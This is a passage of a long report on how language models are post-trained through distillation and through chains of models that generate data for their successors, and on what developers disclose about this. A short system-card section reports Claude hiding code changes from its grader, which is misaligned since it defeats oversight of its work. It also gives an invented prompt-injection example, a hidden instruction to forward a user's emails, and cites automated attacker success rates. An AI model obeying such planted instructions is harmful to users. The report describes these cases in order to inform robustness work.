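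The student ended above its best teacher on eight of 12 tests, usually by less than a point. It gained much less from the search teacher, the only one in this comparison that the developers had trained by SFT instead of RL. Distillation can reduce the see-saw effect without removing it. The student's creative writing score fell by almost four points, even though its teacher for that skill was its own starting version, presumably to keep the skill as it was.

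NVIDIA added a second round, in which its developers trained new specialists starting from the merged student, then distilled from both the new specialists and the first-round teachers. Ma and colleagues tested a similar second round on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller model from Alibaba, but retrained only the specialists for mathematics and following instructions. The merged student recovered 94% of the first specialists' gain over the original student after the first round and 99% after the second. This result is promising, but it is weak evidence about the effect of many more rounds. Whether these rounds form a within-run loop depends on what the later teachers contribute.

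NVIDIA also used MOPD for a later model, but *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some scores peaked within a few steps and then declined as distillation continued. In the second stage, the developers limited how strongly training could push the student away from a token to which its teacher assigned a very low probability.

### One token or the whole vocabulary

Scoring only the student's chosen token takes little compute but is noisy. In the three-token example, the student writes the first token 70% of the time and gets a score of −0.34, which doesn't show that the specialist gives the third token a higher probability than the student does. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this noise often makes training unstable. DeepSeek therefore compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

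Storing the teacher's probabilities would take a lot of space, because the vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, each position in a response needs a probability for every one of them, and some responses are very long. DeepSeek instead saves the teacher's internal state from just before the final calculation, which is much smaller, and computes the probabilities when the student needs them. It also sorts the training examples by teacher, so that the hardware has to hold only one teacher's final layer at a time.

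Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the models. Ma and colleagues compared the single-token score with a middle option that uses the teacher's 64 most probable tokens. The single-token score did slightly better overall when the specialists were trained from the student's own starting point. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite result for a student with 0.8 billion parameters, distilled from five document-reading specialists with 4 billion parameters each. The developers suggest that a small student benefits from information about several candidate tokens.

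*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) goes further and discards the size of the score. Each token gets +1 if the teacher's probability is higher than the student's and −1 if it is lower, with comparable or better results. If this holds for very large models, most of the benefit comes from the direction of each correction. DeepSeek's description of its method includes no comparison with the simpler versions at its own scale, where an unstable run would be far more expensive.

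### Why teacher and student usually share an origin

Ma and colleagues tested whether the strongest available model makes the best teacher. They replaced their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and stronger model, and kept everything else the same.

| Mathematics teacher | Tokens compared | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before distillation) | | 45.4 | 54.5 |
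| Specialist trained from the student | Student's token only | 51.5 | 65.3 |
| Specialist trained from the student | Teacher's top 64 | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Student's token only | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Teacher's top 64 | 0.9 | 0.4 |

The last run collapsed around step 18. The student's probabilities began to fluctuate wildly, and it lost almost all its ability in mathematics. Its scores for fixing software stayed normal because the original specialist was still its teacher for that task.

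The student started much further from the larger model than from the specialist, with a reverse KL of about 0.19 per token compared with 0.04. If a teacher gives low probabilities to most of what the student writes, the scores are mostly negative, so they push the student away from its own text without giving it much to move towards. The student's choices also became less varied in the single-token run, where their entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) fell from 0.30 to 0.21. With the specialist as teacher, it stayed near 0.30. Reverse KL can make rare options less likely, but there was no general narrowing in the runs where teacher and student started close together.

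Both models in the failed runs belong to the Qwen3 family, so a shared vocabulary and developer weren't enough to make distillation work. Ma and colleagues had fine-tuned the student, partly on other models' reasoning traces, which probably made its writing less like that of the teacher, Qwen3-235B-A22B. They also didn't adjust the training settings for the new teacher. The experiment shows that a developer can't simply swap in a stronger teacher, but it doesn't rule out using an outside teacher.

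According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Alibaba trained its small Qwen3 models by on-policy distillation from a large Qwen3 model. Alibaba reports that this took about a tenth of the GPU-hours that RL would have needed and gave better results. As with DeepSeek's distilled models, the saving depends on already having a strong teacher. In the newer merging pipelines, by contrast, Hugging Face notes that the teachers are usually no larger than the student and are better only in their own domain.

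A shared origin also provides the teacher's weights and a common vocabulary, both of which are needed to match probabilities. If the student generates "Canberra" as one token and the teacher would split it into "Can" and "berra", there is no single teacher probability to compare with the student's. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) uses specialists that share the student's vocabulary and architecture, and measures how much the student's and teacher's most probable tokens overlap. When the overlap is low, the student learns less easily from the teacher.

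The student also has to be reasonably good already because, as *Building Multi-Task Agentic LLMs via Two-Phase Distillation* (2026) explains, it produces all the training text. If the student never opens the right file, the specialist never scores the steps that come after. Most of these difficulties don't arise when the specialist began as a copy of the student and the student has already been through SFT.

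For these reasons, on-policy distillation mostly stays within one developer's family of models. But a developer that uses only its own models in this stage may have depended on outside teachers earlier. Before the merging stage, the Nemotron 3 Ultra student was trained on SFT data that included 370,000 conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2 operates a computer terminal, 3.5 million programming examples from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and chat responses from GLM-5. Z.ai used outside models less directly. It selected difficult problems for GLM-5's RL partly by checking that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve them.

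### A model that teaches itself with a hint

The closest possible teacher is the student itself with better information. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used this idea to train its coding model Composer 2.5. Hugging Face explains the method: the developers add a hint about the desired behaviour to the model's input, and the model with the hint becomes the teacher for the same model without it. If $\pi$ is the model and $h$ the hint, then

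$$q(k)=\pi(k\mid x,h,y_{<t}) \qquad p(k)=\pi(k\mid x,y_{<t})$$

As an invented example, suppose Composer 2.5 often changes a file without running the tests, and the hint is an instruction to run them after every change. Just after saving a file, the model might give a test command a probability of 60% with the hint and 10% without it. If the student writes the test command, the command's score is $\log(0.6/0.1)\approx +1.8$. After enough updates based on such scores, the model runs the tests without the hint.

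This method scores each token by how much the hint changes its probability, whereas Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment train the model on finished text. The hint barely changes the probabilities at most points, so the scores there are close to zero and the correction is concentrated on the few tokens where the hint matters.

The teacher and student have the same vocabulary and weights and differ only in their input, so the student is always able to produce the teacher's behaviour. The shared weights are also the method's main limit, because a hint can't help if the model doesn't know how to run the tests. The new information comes from whoever or whatever writes the hints, so the model learns a bad habit if a hint is wrong. Hugging Face gives no scores for this part of Composer 2.5's training, so it is unclear how much it helped.

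Researchers at Thinking Machines, a US company, similarly used an earlier version of a model as its teacher. They fine-tuned the model on material from a new domain, then distilled from the version before fine-tuning. This restored behaviour that the fine-tuning had erased, while keeping the new knowledge. GLM-5's last training stage applies the same idea to a series of earlier stages.

### How much the method adds

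Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with five other ways to combine specialists in mathematics, following instructions and fixing software. They started every method from the same model and measured how much of the specialists' gain it kept:

| Method | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 94% |
| RL on all three domains together | 88% |
| Adding up the changes to the specialists' weights | 86% |
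| SFT on the specialists' text | 82% |
| RL on one domain after another | 78% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 33% |

RL on one domain after another made the model lose some of its earlier gains, which is the problem MOPD is meant to prevent. The model kept 98% of its gain in instruction following, the first domain, but only 57% of its gain in mathematics, the second. Its mathematics scores fell while it trained on software.

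On instruction following and software tasks, MOPD matched its teachers after about 25,000 to 30,000 responses, while RL on all domains together needed 150,000 to 180,000. The MOPD figure excludes the 150,000 to 175,000 responses used to train each specialist beforehand. With those included, MOPD doesn't save compute. It does save time, because teams can train their specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to start again.

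Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, challenge the claim that MOPD produces better models than SFT. They suspected that earlier comparisons had used badly tuned SFT, so they tuned the learning rate separately for each method and kept only the specialists' successful responses. The best learning rates for SFT were about five times higher than those for MOPD. They tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters on two combinations of specialists and found no consistent advantage for MOPD in the specialists' own domains.

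MOPD used far more compute than SFT. For Qwen3-8B, it took 383 GPU-hours on one combination of specialists, compared with 26 for SFT. On the other combination, which consisted entirely of agent tasks, it took 416, compared with 18. Most of MOPD's time went to generating the student's responses. The SFT figures exclude the one-time compute for generating the specialists' text, which developers can reuse for many training runs. These results are consistent with Alibaba's claim about Qwen3, because on-policy distillation can use much less compute than RL and still use much more than SFT.

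Xie and colleagues also repeated four published comparisons of on-policy distillation and SFT. The gap between the two methods shrank in all four but didn't always disappear. Open-MOPD had originally reported scores of 31.2 for on-policy distillation and 25.7 for SFT, while the repeat produced 32.6 and 32.1. Most of the improvement came from removing failed responses. In OpenThoughts, by contrast, filtering answers didn't clearly help, which suggests that filtering's value depends on the task and the teacher.

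The on-policy method may better protect the student's other skills. When a student with 1.7 billion parameters learned agent tasks from specialists with 8 billion, SFT kept 99% of the teachers' gain but lowered the student's scores on other kinds of task by an average of 14.8 points. MOPD kept only 73% of the gain but lowered those scores by 3.3 points. With specialists of the student's own size, the difference was much smaller.

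Combining the weights directly took even less compute. Xie and colleagues found that the best version recovered 99% of the gains for Qwen3-8B, but 87% for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. *A Fisher-Geometric View of Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the good result. If specialists stay close to their shared starting point, MOPD and one form of weight merging approximately minimise the same quantity. The approximation gets worse as the specialists move further apart, so it is least reliable after long RL runs, when developers most want a good merging method.

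A student can also score well in the specialists' domains but get worse at harder problems. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained specialists from Qwen3-8B on sets of mathematics problems and distilled each into a fresh copy of the same model. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on the easier tests, but scored 8.6 points lower than the original Qwen3-8B on harder competition problems.

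Part of that loss came from the specialists, which had themselves dropped by 11.4 points. But the student still lost about three points when its teacher was the larger Qwen3-32B, which was better than the student on the hard problems. Replacing a tenth of the training prompts with a broader set of mathematics problems removed the loss. The student evidently needs prompts that bring out a skill, even if its teacher already has it.

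A student may also fail to combine skills that MOPD has merged successfully. Wang and colleagues taught a student coding from one teacher and reading long documents from another. It improved at both, but its score on coding questions about long documents stayed at 44, while the two teachers scored 50 and 58. The experiments used narrow public datasets, mostly with 8-billion-parameter students, and the researchers acknowledge that frontier developers use much broader data. The losses may therefore differ in size for a model like DeepSeek-V4, but a developer would only see them by testing tasks that no specialist trained on.

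Not every developer has adopted the method. Xie and colleagues list Moonshot's Kimi K3 among the models that use MOPD, but report that Step 3.5 Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, instead uses SFT on text from its specialists, as does MAI-Thinking-1. NVIDIA used MOPD for Nemotron 3.5 Super but not for the smaller Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

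## Chains of models reconstructed from technical reports

The best-documented multi-generation loops occur within the development of a single model, where one checkpoint generates data for the next. Alibaba and DeepSeek have also used earlier models to generate data for later ones. Other chains cross from one developer to another, often through a published dataset. The chains traced here are short, with one to three documented transfers of data from one model to the next.

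### How to trace a chain

Reconstructing a chain means starting with a recent model's technical report, finding which model generated a particular part of the training data, and then looking for the same information in that model's report. A link counts here only if a report or dataset card names the generating model and explains how the developer used its output, as in "QwQ-32B wrote the answers to the Python problems." Statements such as "we added high-quality synthetic data" don't qualify because they don't name the model.

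In each link of a chain, one model's text, scores or probabilities become training data for another model. Copying a model's weights and training them further doesn't count as a link, because the developer starts with everything the model has learned, including rare behaviour that a sample of its text might miss. Reusing a dataset doesn't add a link either, because the second student trains on the same text as the first.

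These counts are minimums, since a developer may leave out a generator or not know where a dataset came from.

### Llama 3's six rounds

Lambert and Timbers describe Llama 3's post-training as six rounds. In each round, people supplied new prompts and compared responses, and Meta trained a reward model on their choices. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the best checkpoint from the previous round usually wrote 10 to 30 responses to each prompt. The reward model picked the best one, and Meta fine-tuned the next model on the chosen responses. A habit in the first round's model could therefore be passed from one model to the next up to five times.

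Meta also used earlier versions of Llama 3 to write data that would have been tedious for people to produce. To create questions about long documents, it split each document into pieces of 8,000 tokens and had an earlier version write questions and answers about randomly chosen pieces. The new model then trained on those questions with the whole document as input. Its task was harder than the earlier version's because it had to find the relevant passage in the full document instead of being given it.

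A strict filter can narrow the data, as Meta found with code. Earlier versions of Llama 3 judged each response for correctness and style, and Meta kept only those that passed on both. Benchmark scores fell at first because the filter had disproportionately removed examples with difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the hardest examples until they passed. Meta could detect the problem because benchmarks covered the affected skill, but it might not have noticed the loss of an unusual coding style that no benchmark tests.

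Sampling temperature also affected variety. For languages other than English, Meta tried random temperatures between 0.2 and 1 in the early rounds. High temperatures made responses more creative, but the model sometimes switched languages for no reason, so Meta compromised on a constant 0.6 in the final round.

People contributed throughout. Human annotations made up only 2.4% of the multilingual fine-tuning data, but people also supplied the prompts for the 18.8% that came from rejection sampling. For tool use, Meta first fine-tuned the model on examples generated by earlier checkpoints so that annotators would have less to correct. The annotators then chose between two messages at each step, or edited one if both had major problems.

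### Nemotron-4 340B replaces its teacher

NVIDIA's loop began with another company's model. *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes two rounds, which ran while NVIDIA was still pretraining its own base model:

1. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Mistral, generated dialogues and preference data. NVIDIA trained an intermediate checkpoint of its base model on them, which produced 340B-Interm-1-Instruct.
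2. This new model outperformed Mixtral and replaced it as the generator. NVIDIA used its data to train a better base checkpoint, which produced 340B-Interm-2-Chat.

The second assistant started from a base checkpoint rather than from the first assistant, so it could learn the first assistant's way of answering only from the data, even though the two shared pretraining. NVIDIA found that the teacher didn't limit how good the student could get. It explained that either a stronger base model or better data is enough to produce a stronger assistant.

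NVIDIA's pipeline generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training. People annotated about 20,000 examples, half of them for SFT. The other half, a set of human ratings called HelpSteer2, was used to train the reward model and for preference training.

Those 10,000 ratings had a disproportionate influence, because the reward model trained on them removed weak dialogues and ranked many of the preference pairs. In early versions of the dataset, NVIDIA had asked a language model to compare the responses instead. On pairs that were difficult to tell apart, the language model chose correctly 54% of the time, compared with 87% for the reward model. Where a prompt had a known answer or a checkable instruction, a program decided which response was better.

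NVIDIA generated the dialogues with greedy sampling, which always takes the most probable next token, so a given prompt produces the same answer every time. NVIDIA therefore had to vary the prompts to get varied answers. It collected 3,000 topics, about 12,000 Python keywords and 17,000 mathematical ones, and gave the simulated users different personalities. It also added real prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Mixtral's answers to the real prompts scored lower for helpfulness than its answers to the synthetic ones, which suggests that the real prompts were harder.

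The preference data was more varied because several intermediate models wrote the answers. The released model, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, probably trained on data from 340B-Interm-2-Chat, but this last link is an inference from the description of repeated rounds.

NVIDIA continued to use outside teachers, and by 2026 the SFT data for Nemotron 3 Ultra included text from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5. The model's two rounds of specialist merging also formed a loop. The new teachers started from the first student's weights, and the next student learned from those teachers' output probabilities.

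### DeepSeek's models help to train each other

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later. Each contributed to the other's training, which was possible because each name covers several checkpoints and datasets.

V3's reasoning data passed through two hand-overs. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an internal R1 model whose answers were accurate but too long, badly formatted and prone to overthinking. DeepSeek therefore trained an expert model for each domain as an intermediary:

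1. For each problem, the expert learned from two examples. One paired the problem with its original, ordinary response. The other paired it with R1's response and an instruction to reflect and check the work.
2. Several hundred steps of RL taught the expert to combine the two styles even without the instruction.
3. The expert wrote new responses, and DeepSeek used rejection sampling to select the ones for V3.

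DeepSeek trained one version of an older model, V2.5, on the experts' data and another on short reasoning examples. The version trained on the experts' data scored 83.2 on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 74.6 for the other version. On a programming test, it scored 37.4 compared with 31.1. Its mathematics answers were also almost twice as long, averaging 1,510 tokens compared with 769. DeepSeek had designed the step that produced the experts' data partly to control R1's tendency to write at length, but that tendency evidently persisted.

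DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote the answers for creative writing, role-play and simple questions in V3's fine-tuning set, and human annotators checked them for accuracy. *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, puts the whole set at 1.5 million examples. V3 also judged responses to open-ended questions, combining several votes into one verdict. Taking the majority of six votes raised its score on a test of judging ability from 87.0 to 89.6.

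R1 in turn reused non-reasoning examples from V3's training data. V2.5 had generated the answers in those examples, so R1 was learning directly from V2.5's text. According to the same review, V3 also served as a judge, deciding which of R1's reasoning samples to keep when rules couldn't verify them.

Both models also started from V3-Base. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1's main fine-tuning stage began again from that base model, so R1 was trained on reasoning examples written by an earlier checkpoint but didn't inherit that checkpoint's weights. The internal R1 model that helped to train V3 may also have started from V3-Base, but DeepSeek's V3 report doesn't identify the checkpoint.

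| Model | Starting weights | Named sources of model-written data |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | V3-Base | V2.5; domain experts trained partly on an internal R1's answers |
| R1 | V3-Base | R1-Zero; an intermediate checkpoint; V3's fine-tuning data |
| V3.2 | V3.1-Terminus, an update of V3, after further pretraining | Specialists trained from V3.2's own base; agents based on V3.2 |
| V4 | New pretraining | Its own specialists, through their token probabilities |

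For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialist models for writing, general question-answering and six other domains, including mathematics, programming and web search. All of them started from the same V3.2 base checkpoint. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a model trained on the specialists' text performed only slightly worse than they did, and that further RL effectively closed the gap.

Agents based on V3.2 also produced many of the tasks for that RL. To create a search task, one agent looked up an obscure subject and wrote a question and answer about it. Other agents with different checkpoints and instructions tried to answer the question, and another agent checked all the answers by searching. DeepSeek kept the 50,275 questions for which the reference answer was correct and every other attempt was wrong.

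For coding, a V3.2 agent built working software environments around real bug fixes from GitHub. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests. Another set had 4,417 general tasks, such as planning a trip, and both the tasks and their environments were generated. DeepSeek kept only general tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts. Models wrote the prompts for about 64% of the 85,267 agent tasks.

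A version of V3.2 thus shaped the tasks on which V3.2 trained, a within-run loop. DeepSeek doesn't name the checkpoint, but it must predate the finished model. The search filter keeps questions that current agents get wrong, but the rule for general tasks discards anything the model can't yet do. In both cases, running the code and searching the web provided outside checks.

The link from V3.2 to V4 is much less certain. DeepSeek pretrained V4 on more than 32 trillion tokens, with a different architecture and new model sizes, so V4 didn't inherit V3.2's weights. DeepSeek adapted V3.2's method for training specialists, but *DeepSeek-V4* doesn't identify the model that generated the specialists' fine-tuning data. V3.2 is the obvious candidate, since DeepSeek had already used it to build tasks. So far, DeepSeek has documented only that it adapted this method and built V4's pretraining corpus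 on V3's.

Model-generated text may also have entered through pretraining. DeepSeek's model card for V3.2 lists public internet data and licensed data as the main sources, and either could include text from other models. For V4, DeepSeek filtered out batches of automatically generated and templated web pages to reduce the risk of model collapse, but this doesn't show how much model-generated text remained.

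### Qwen2.5 as a source for Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen series has the clearest successor loop between separately pretrained models. According to the 2025 Qwen3 Technical Report, Qwen2.5 models supplied pretraining data for Qwen3 in two ways. Qwen2.5-VL, a version that can read images, extracted text from many PDF-like documents, and Qwen2.5 then cleaned up the text. Qwen2.5 and its mathematics and coding versions also wrote trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code.

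If Qwen2.5-VL misreads a table, the error affects only that document, but a gap in Qwen2.5's knowledge of a subject could affect every textbook it writes on that subject.

Alibaba had done something similar a generation earlier, using Qwen2 models to generate some of the mathematics, code and general-knowledge text in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 were therefore each trained partly on text generated by their predecessor. An error in Qwen2's text could reach Qwen3 by this route only if Qwen2.5 learned it and then reproduced it.

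### Chains between developers

The reasoning version of Olmo 3 is at the end of several chains, and its developers published enough to trace them. In one, DeepSeek's R1-Zero supplied the starter set for a checkpoint, the checkpoint wrote the reasoning examples for training R1, and R1 answered Olmo 3's chat and safety prompts. DeepSeek kept only solutions with correct answers in the first two steps, but most of R1's chat answers for Olmo 3 had no equivalent check.

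A shorter chain may matter more for how Olmo 3 talks to people. V2.5's general answers went into V3's fine-tuning data. R1's training reused that data, and R1 then answered the chat prompts used to train Olmo 3. As an invented example, suppose V2.5 ended nearly all its medical answers with the same reminder to see a doctor. Annotators checking for accuracy would have had no reason to delete it, so R1 could have learned the habit and repeated it in the answers used to train Olmo 3. This chain has only two hand-overs, and neither check would have removed the reminder.

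Another chain passes through a public dataset. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data includes a version of OpenThoughts, for which QwQ-32B wrote the answers. QwQ-32B is a further-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, and Qwen2.5 had trained partly on text from Qwen2. Four models are involved, but they are connected in different ways:

- Qwen2 to Qwen2.5: data
- Qwen2.5 to QwQ-32B: weights
- QwQ-32B to Olmo 3: data, through OpenThoughts

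QwQ-32B started with Qwen2.5's weights, while Olmo 3 was trained on QwQ-32B's answers to the OpenThoughts questions, which cover mathematics, programming and science. If Qwen2.5 could write in a minority dialect, QwQ-32B may have kept that ability, but Olmo 3 would have had little chance to learn it from those answers.

In a preference dataset, a model's answers can also serve as examples of what to avoid. Alpaca, which was trained on outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, wrote some of the answers in UltraFeedback. It was among the weaker models in the pool, so its answers were probably often the rejected ones. In Olmo 3's preference pairs, Qwen3 0.6B's answers are the rejected ones by design. The length of a chain is therefore a poor guide to how closely its last model resembles its first.

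Many other published datasets depend directly on R1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reviews attempts to reproduce R1's distilled models and finds that their fine-tuning sets typically pair mathematics or coding problems with reasoning traces from R1. Because many students learn directly from one teacher rather than in a chain, errors don't build up over generations, but all the students may share the same ones. A developer that later combines several of these students as teachers would get less variety than from the same number of unrelated models.

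### Family trees of datasets

Researchers have begun to trace which post-training datasets were built from others. *OpenDataArena* (2025) reports that data created entirely from scratch is rare and that most new open datasets rework existing ones by rewriting questions, combining examples, selecting among sampled answers, or adding answers from a stronger model.

The largest of the maps described here comes from Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*. They chose 83 popular text datasets, based on downloads, likes and citations, and built a system of agents to trace each one's sources:

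1. One agent reads the dataset's page on Hugging Face and finds related papers, code repositories and blog posts.
2. Other agents read these documents and list the datasets that contributed to it, with the type of use, the supporting evidence and a confidence rating. They exclude datasets that appear only as tests or comparisons.
3. Another agent merges duplicate names and removes impossible links, such as a source that came out after the dataset supposedly derived from it.
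4. The system repeats the process for each source until it finds no earlier one or reaches a dataset from before 2020.

The agents ran on GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their map contains 430 datasets and 971 links.

| Field | Datasets | Average depth | Share with no traceable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 | 2.92 | 38% |
| Science | 44 | 2.82 | 48% |
| Code | 98 | 2.12 | 44% |
| General | 285 | 1.05 | 68% |

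The counts add up to more than 430, presumably because some datasets belong to more than one field. Mathematics has the deepest structure because developers keep reworking the same few collections. MATH contributed directly to 19 other datasets, and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, contributed to 14. NuminaMath, which descends from both, contributed to 13.

The links connect datasets, so an average depth of 2.92 doesn't mean that mathematics data has passed through three models. A new dataset may just combine two old ones or pair human-written questions with a model's answers. The map can also miss generations of models. If a developer has QwQ-32B write a dataset from scratch, Li and colleagues' method would record no earlier dataset, although QwQ-32B descends from a model that trained on Qwen2's text. A complete map would need links between models as well as between datasets.

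The study gives more direct evidence of how text spreads unnoticed. Among the 83 datasets, 17 had more than 1% redundant examples. The highest share was 46%, in open-instruct-v1, partly because the Self-Instruct data was added to it by more than one route. Test questions spread in the same way, and 19 datasets contained problems from benchmarks. Caco-1.3M included 38% of the problems in Omni-Math, a mathematics benchmark, because its developers used sources that were already contaminated with them.

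Li and colleagues also found fewer new starting points. The number of general datasets with no traceable source fell from 41 in 2024 to 5 in 2025, while the number of mathematics datasets built on others rose from 18 to 33. The fall may partly reflect the method, because datasets from 2025 have had less time to become popular or to serve as sources for others.

The map's accuracy depends on the documentation and on how well the agents read it. People reviewed the links the agents were unsure about, so mistakes the agents were confident in could remain. Missing attribution is harder to fix. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced datasets for RL with automatically checkable answers, partly by hand, and identified five core sources. Three were large collections of earlier datasets. Later datasets had reused a substantial part of the other two without attribution. A method that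 relies on stated sources would miss such links.

### The documented chains compared

The table lists the main chains that can be traced through named generators. Where a row has several generators, the first supplied the first recipient, the second supplied the second, and so on.

| Generator | Data | Recipient | Selection | Human data or outside checks | Documented hand-overs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
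| Llama 3's best earlier checkpoints | Responses, long-document questions, early tool-use examples | Next round's model | Reward model; earlier versions as judges | New human prompts and preferences; running some of the code | Up to 5 |
| Mixtral, then 340B-Interm-1-Instruct | Dialogues and preference pairs | 340B-Interm-1-Instruct, then 340B-Interm-2-Chat | Mostly a reward model | About 20,000 human examples; real prompts; known answers | 2, plus 1 inferred to the released model |
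| An internal R1, then domain experts | Reasoning examples | Domain experts, then V3 | Rejection sampling of the experts' answers | Original responses in the experts' training | 2 |
| V3.2's specialists | Examples in their own domains | V3.2 | Not specified | Answer checks in later RL | 1 |
| V3.2 | Possibly specialists' fine-tuning data | V4 | Unknown | Unknown | None; inferred |
| Qwen2, then Qwen2.5 | Pretraining text | Qwen2.5, then Qwen3 | Reward models for Qwen2's text | Real documents behind the extracted text | 2 |
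| R1-Zero, an intermediate checkpoint, then R1 | Reasoning traces and chat answers | The checkpoint, R1, then Olmo 3 | Correct answers at first; text filters for Olmo 3 | Human rewriting; known answers | 3 |
| QwQ-32B | OpenThoughts answers | Olmo 3 | Selection of questions; OpenThoughts kept all answers | Some human-written questions | 1 |

Every chain here whose details are known includes some information from outside the generator, so none matches the simplest model-collapse experiments, in which each model is trained only on its predecessor's unfiltered text.

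The number of hand-overs from teacher to student is a weak measure of risk. One hand-over with greedy sampling might lose more variety than five with varied sampling and new human prompts.

None of the accounts of these chains tracks a rare behaviour from one model to the next. Developers mostly report benchmark scores and preference ratings, which can improve even as a rare behaviour disappears. The closest measurement is DeepSeek's finding that answers became longer after training on data from its expert models, but that is a change in a common behaviour.

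Measuring a rare behaviour would require many samples from each model. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 responses, a researcher needs about 30,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and far more to tell whether it has become rarer. DeepSeek published the weights of R1-Zero and R1, and the Allen Institute published those of Olmo 3, so outside researchers could take these measurements at three points in that chain.

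## What closed developers disclose

Tracing a chain of models requires reports that name the model used to produce each dataset, and closed developers rarely name one. Most of what they disclose about training data is in system cards (reports they publish when they release a model) and in a summary that EU law now requires. California requires a separate disclosure, and research papers and company posts occasionally add detail.

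### Training data in system cards

System cards are mainly about safety tests and benchmark scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long but covers the training data in one paragraph, most of which is about the company's web crawler. It lists the sources as public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and "synthetic data generated by other models".

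This wording barely changes between releases. The same phrase appears in *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's card for a model released in June 2026. Anthropic (2026) also uses it for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on its Transparency Hub, which summarises the cards. The company's newest models, announced on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), seem to follow the pattern. The blogger thezvi reviewed the new card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and found no meaningful differences in its training section.

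"Other models" could mean earlier versions of Claude, specialist teacher models, another company's open-weight models, or a tool that turns scanned pages into text. The sentence also covers all of training, so the synthetic data could be textbooks for pretraining, answers for fine-tuning, or both.

Anthropic gives a little more detail about human workers, whom it hires through outside platforms to choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour from its models. This fits Lambert's view that leading laboratories still value human preference data, but the card doesn't give the number of human judgments or compare it with the number that models make.

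The test results sometimes include more detail about training than the section on training does. Anthropic reports that during some training exercises, Claude hid code changes from "the automated system that graded its work", so RL on coding included automatic grading. The grader could have been unit tests, a judge model or both, and only a judge model would count as AI feedback.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra also discloses synthetic data outside its training section. The training section mentions only diverse datasets, but the robustness section shows that attacker models generated some of the training data. To give an invented example, an attacker model might write a web page with a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails, and the assistant would learn to ignore the instruction. The attack is synthetic data even if no model wrote the assistant's reply.

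Developers can also use model-written attacks purely for testing. Anthropic describes an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, trained against earlier Claude models. It succeeded in 58% of attempts on coding tasks against Haiku 4.5, but in less than 0.1% against Haiku 5.5. Anthropic presents this as an evaluation and doesn't say whether it trained Haiku 5.5 on similar attacks. Such training could explain the improvement, but so could other changes to training.

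Google and xAI have been about as brief as Anthropic. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro lists AI-generated synthetic data among its data sources. xAI's August 2025 card for Grok 4 mentions "internally generated data", which could have come from employees or models. According to the card, RL used human feedback, model grading and answers that a program can check. Both companies have since released newer models.

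### What Google says about distillation

Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, and its reports on them show most clearly how it uses teachers. The 2024 report on Gemma 2 describes fine-tuning on responses that came mostly from a larger teacher. Google also used on-policy distillation.

Google again used distillation from a large instruction-tuned teacher, which it doesn't name, to post-train Gemma 3 (2025). An RL stage took its rewards from the results of running code, known answers to mathematics problems, and reward models trained on human feedback.

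Google used distillation in Gemma 3's pretraining too. At each position in the text, it sampled 256 tokens according to the teacher's probabilities, set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescaled those of the sampled tokens to add up to 1. This gave the student far more information than a single token would, and Google did not have to store a probability for each of the roughly 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

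The report also helps explain why a weaker teacher sometimes works better. When Google trained a small student, a small teacher worked better in short training runs, but a large teacher worked better in longer ones. Many of the experiments that favour a weaker teacher may have stopped too early, although this wouldn't explain a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, where the traces may have been incomplete.

Google has also confirmed that it uses distillation for its closed models. Its Gemini 1.5 report says that it distilled 1.5 Flash from the larger 1.5 Pro, and its Gemini 2.5 report says that it used distillation for models of Flash size and smaller. As with Gemma 3, Google stored only part of the teacher's distribution. This still required extra storage, which Google judged worthwhile because distillation improved the smaller models so much.

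These reports are stronger evidence than a model card that only lists synthetic data, because they name a method and, for 1.5 Flash, the teacher. But they date from 2024 and 2025, and Google has since released several generations of Flash. Google is unlikely to have abandoned a method it described as so useful, but the reports can't establish what current Flash models learned from or whether Flash models are themselves used as teachers.

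### Claude's constitution as a source of data

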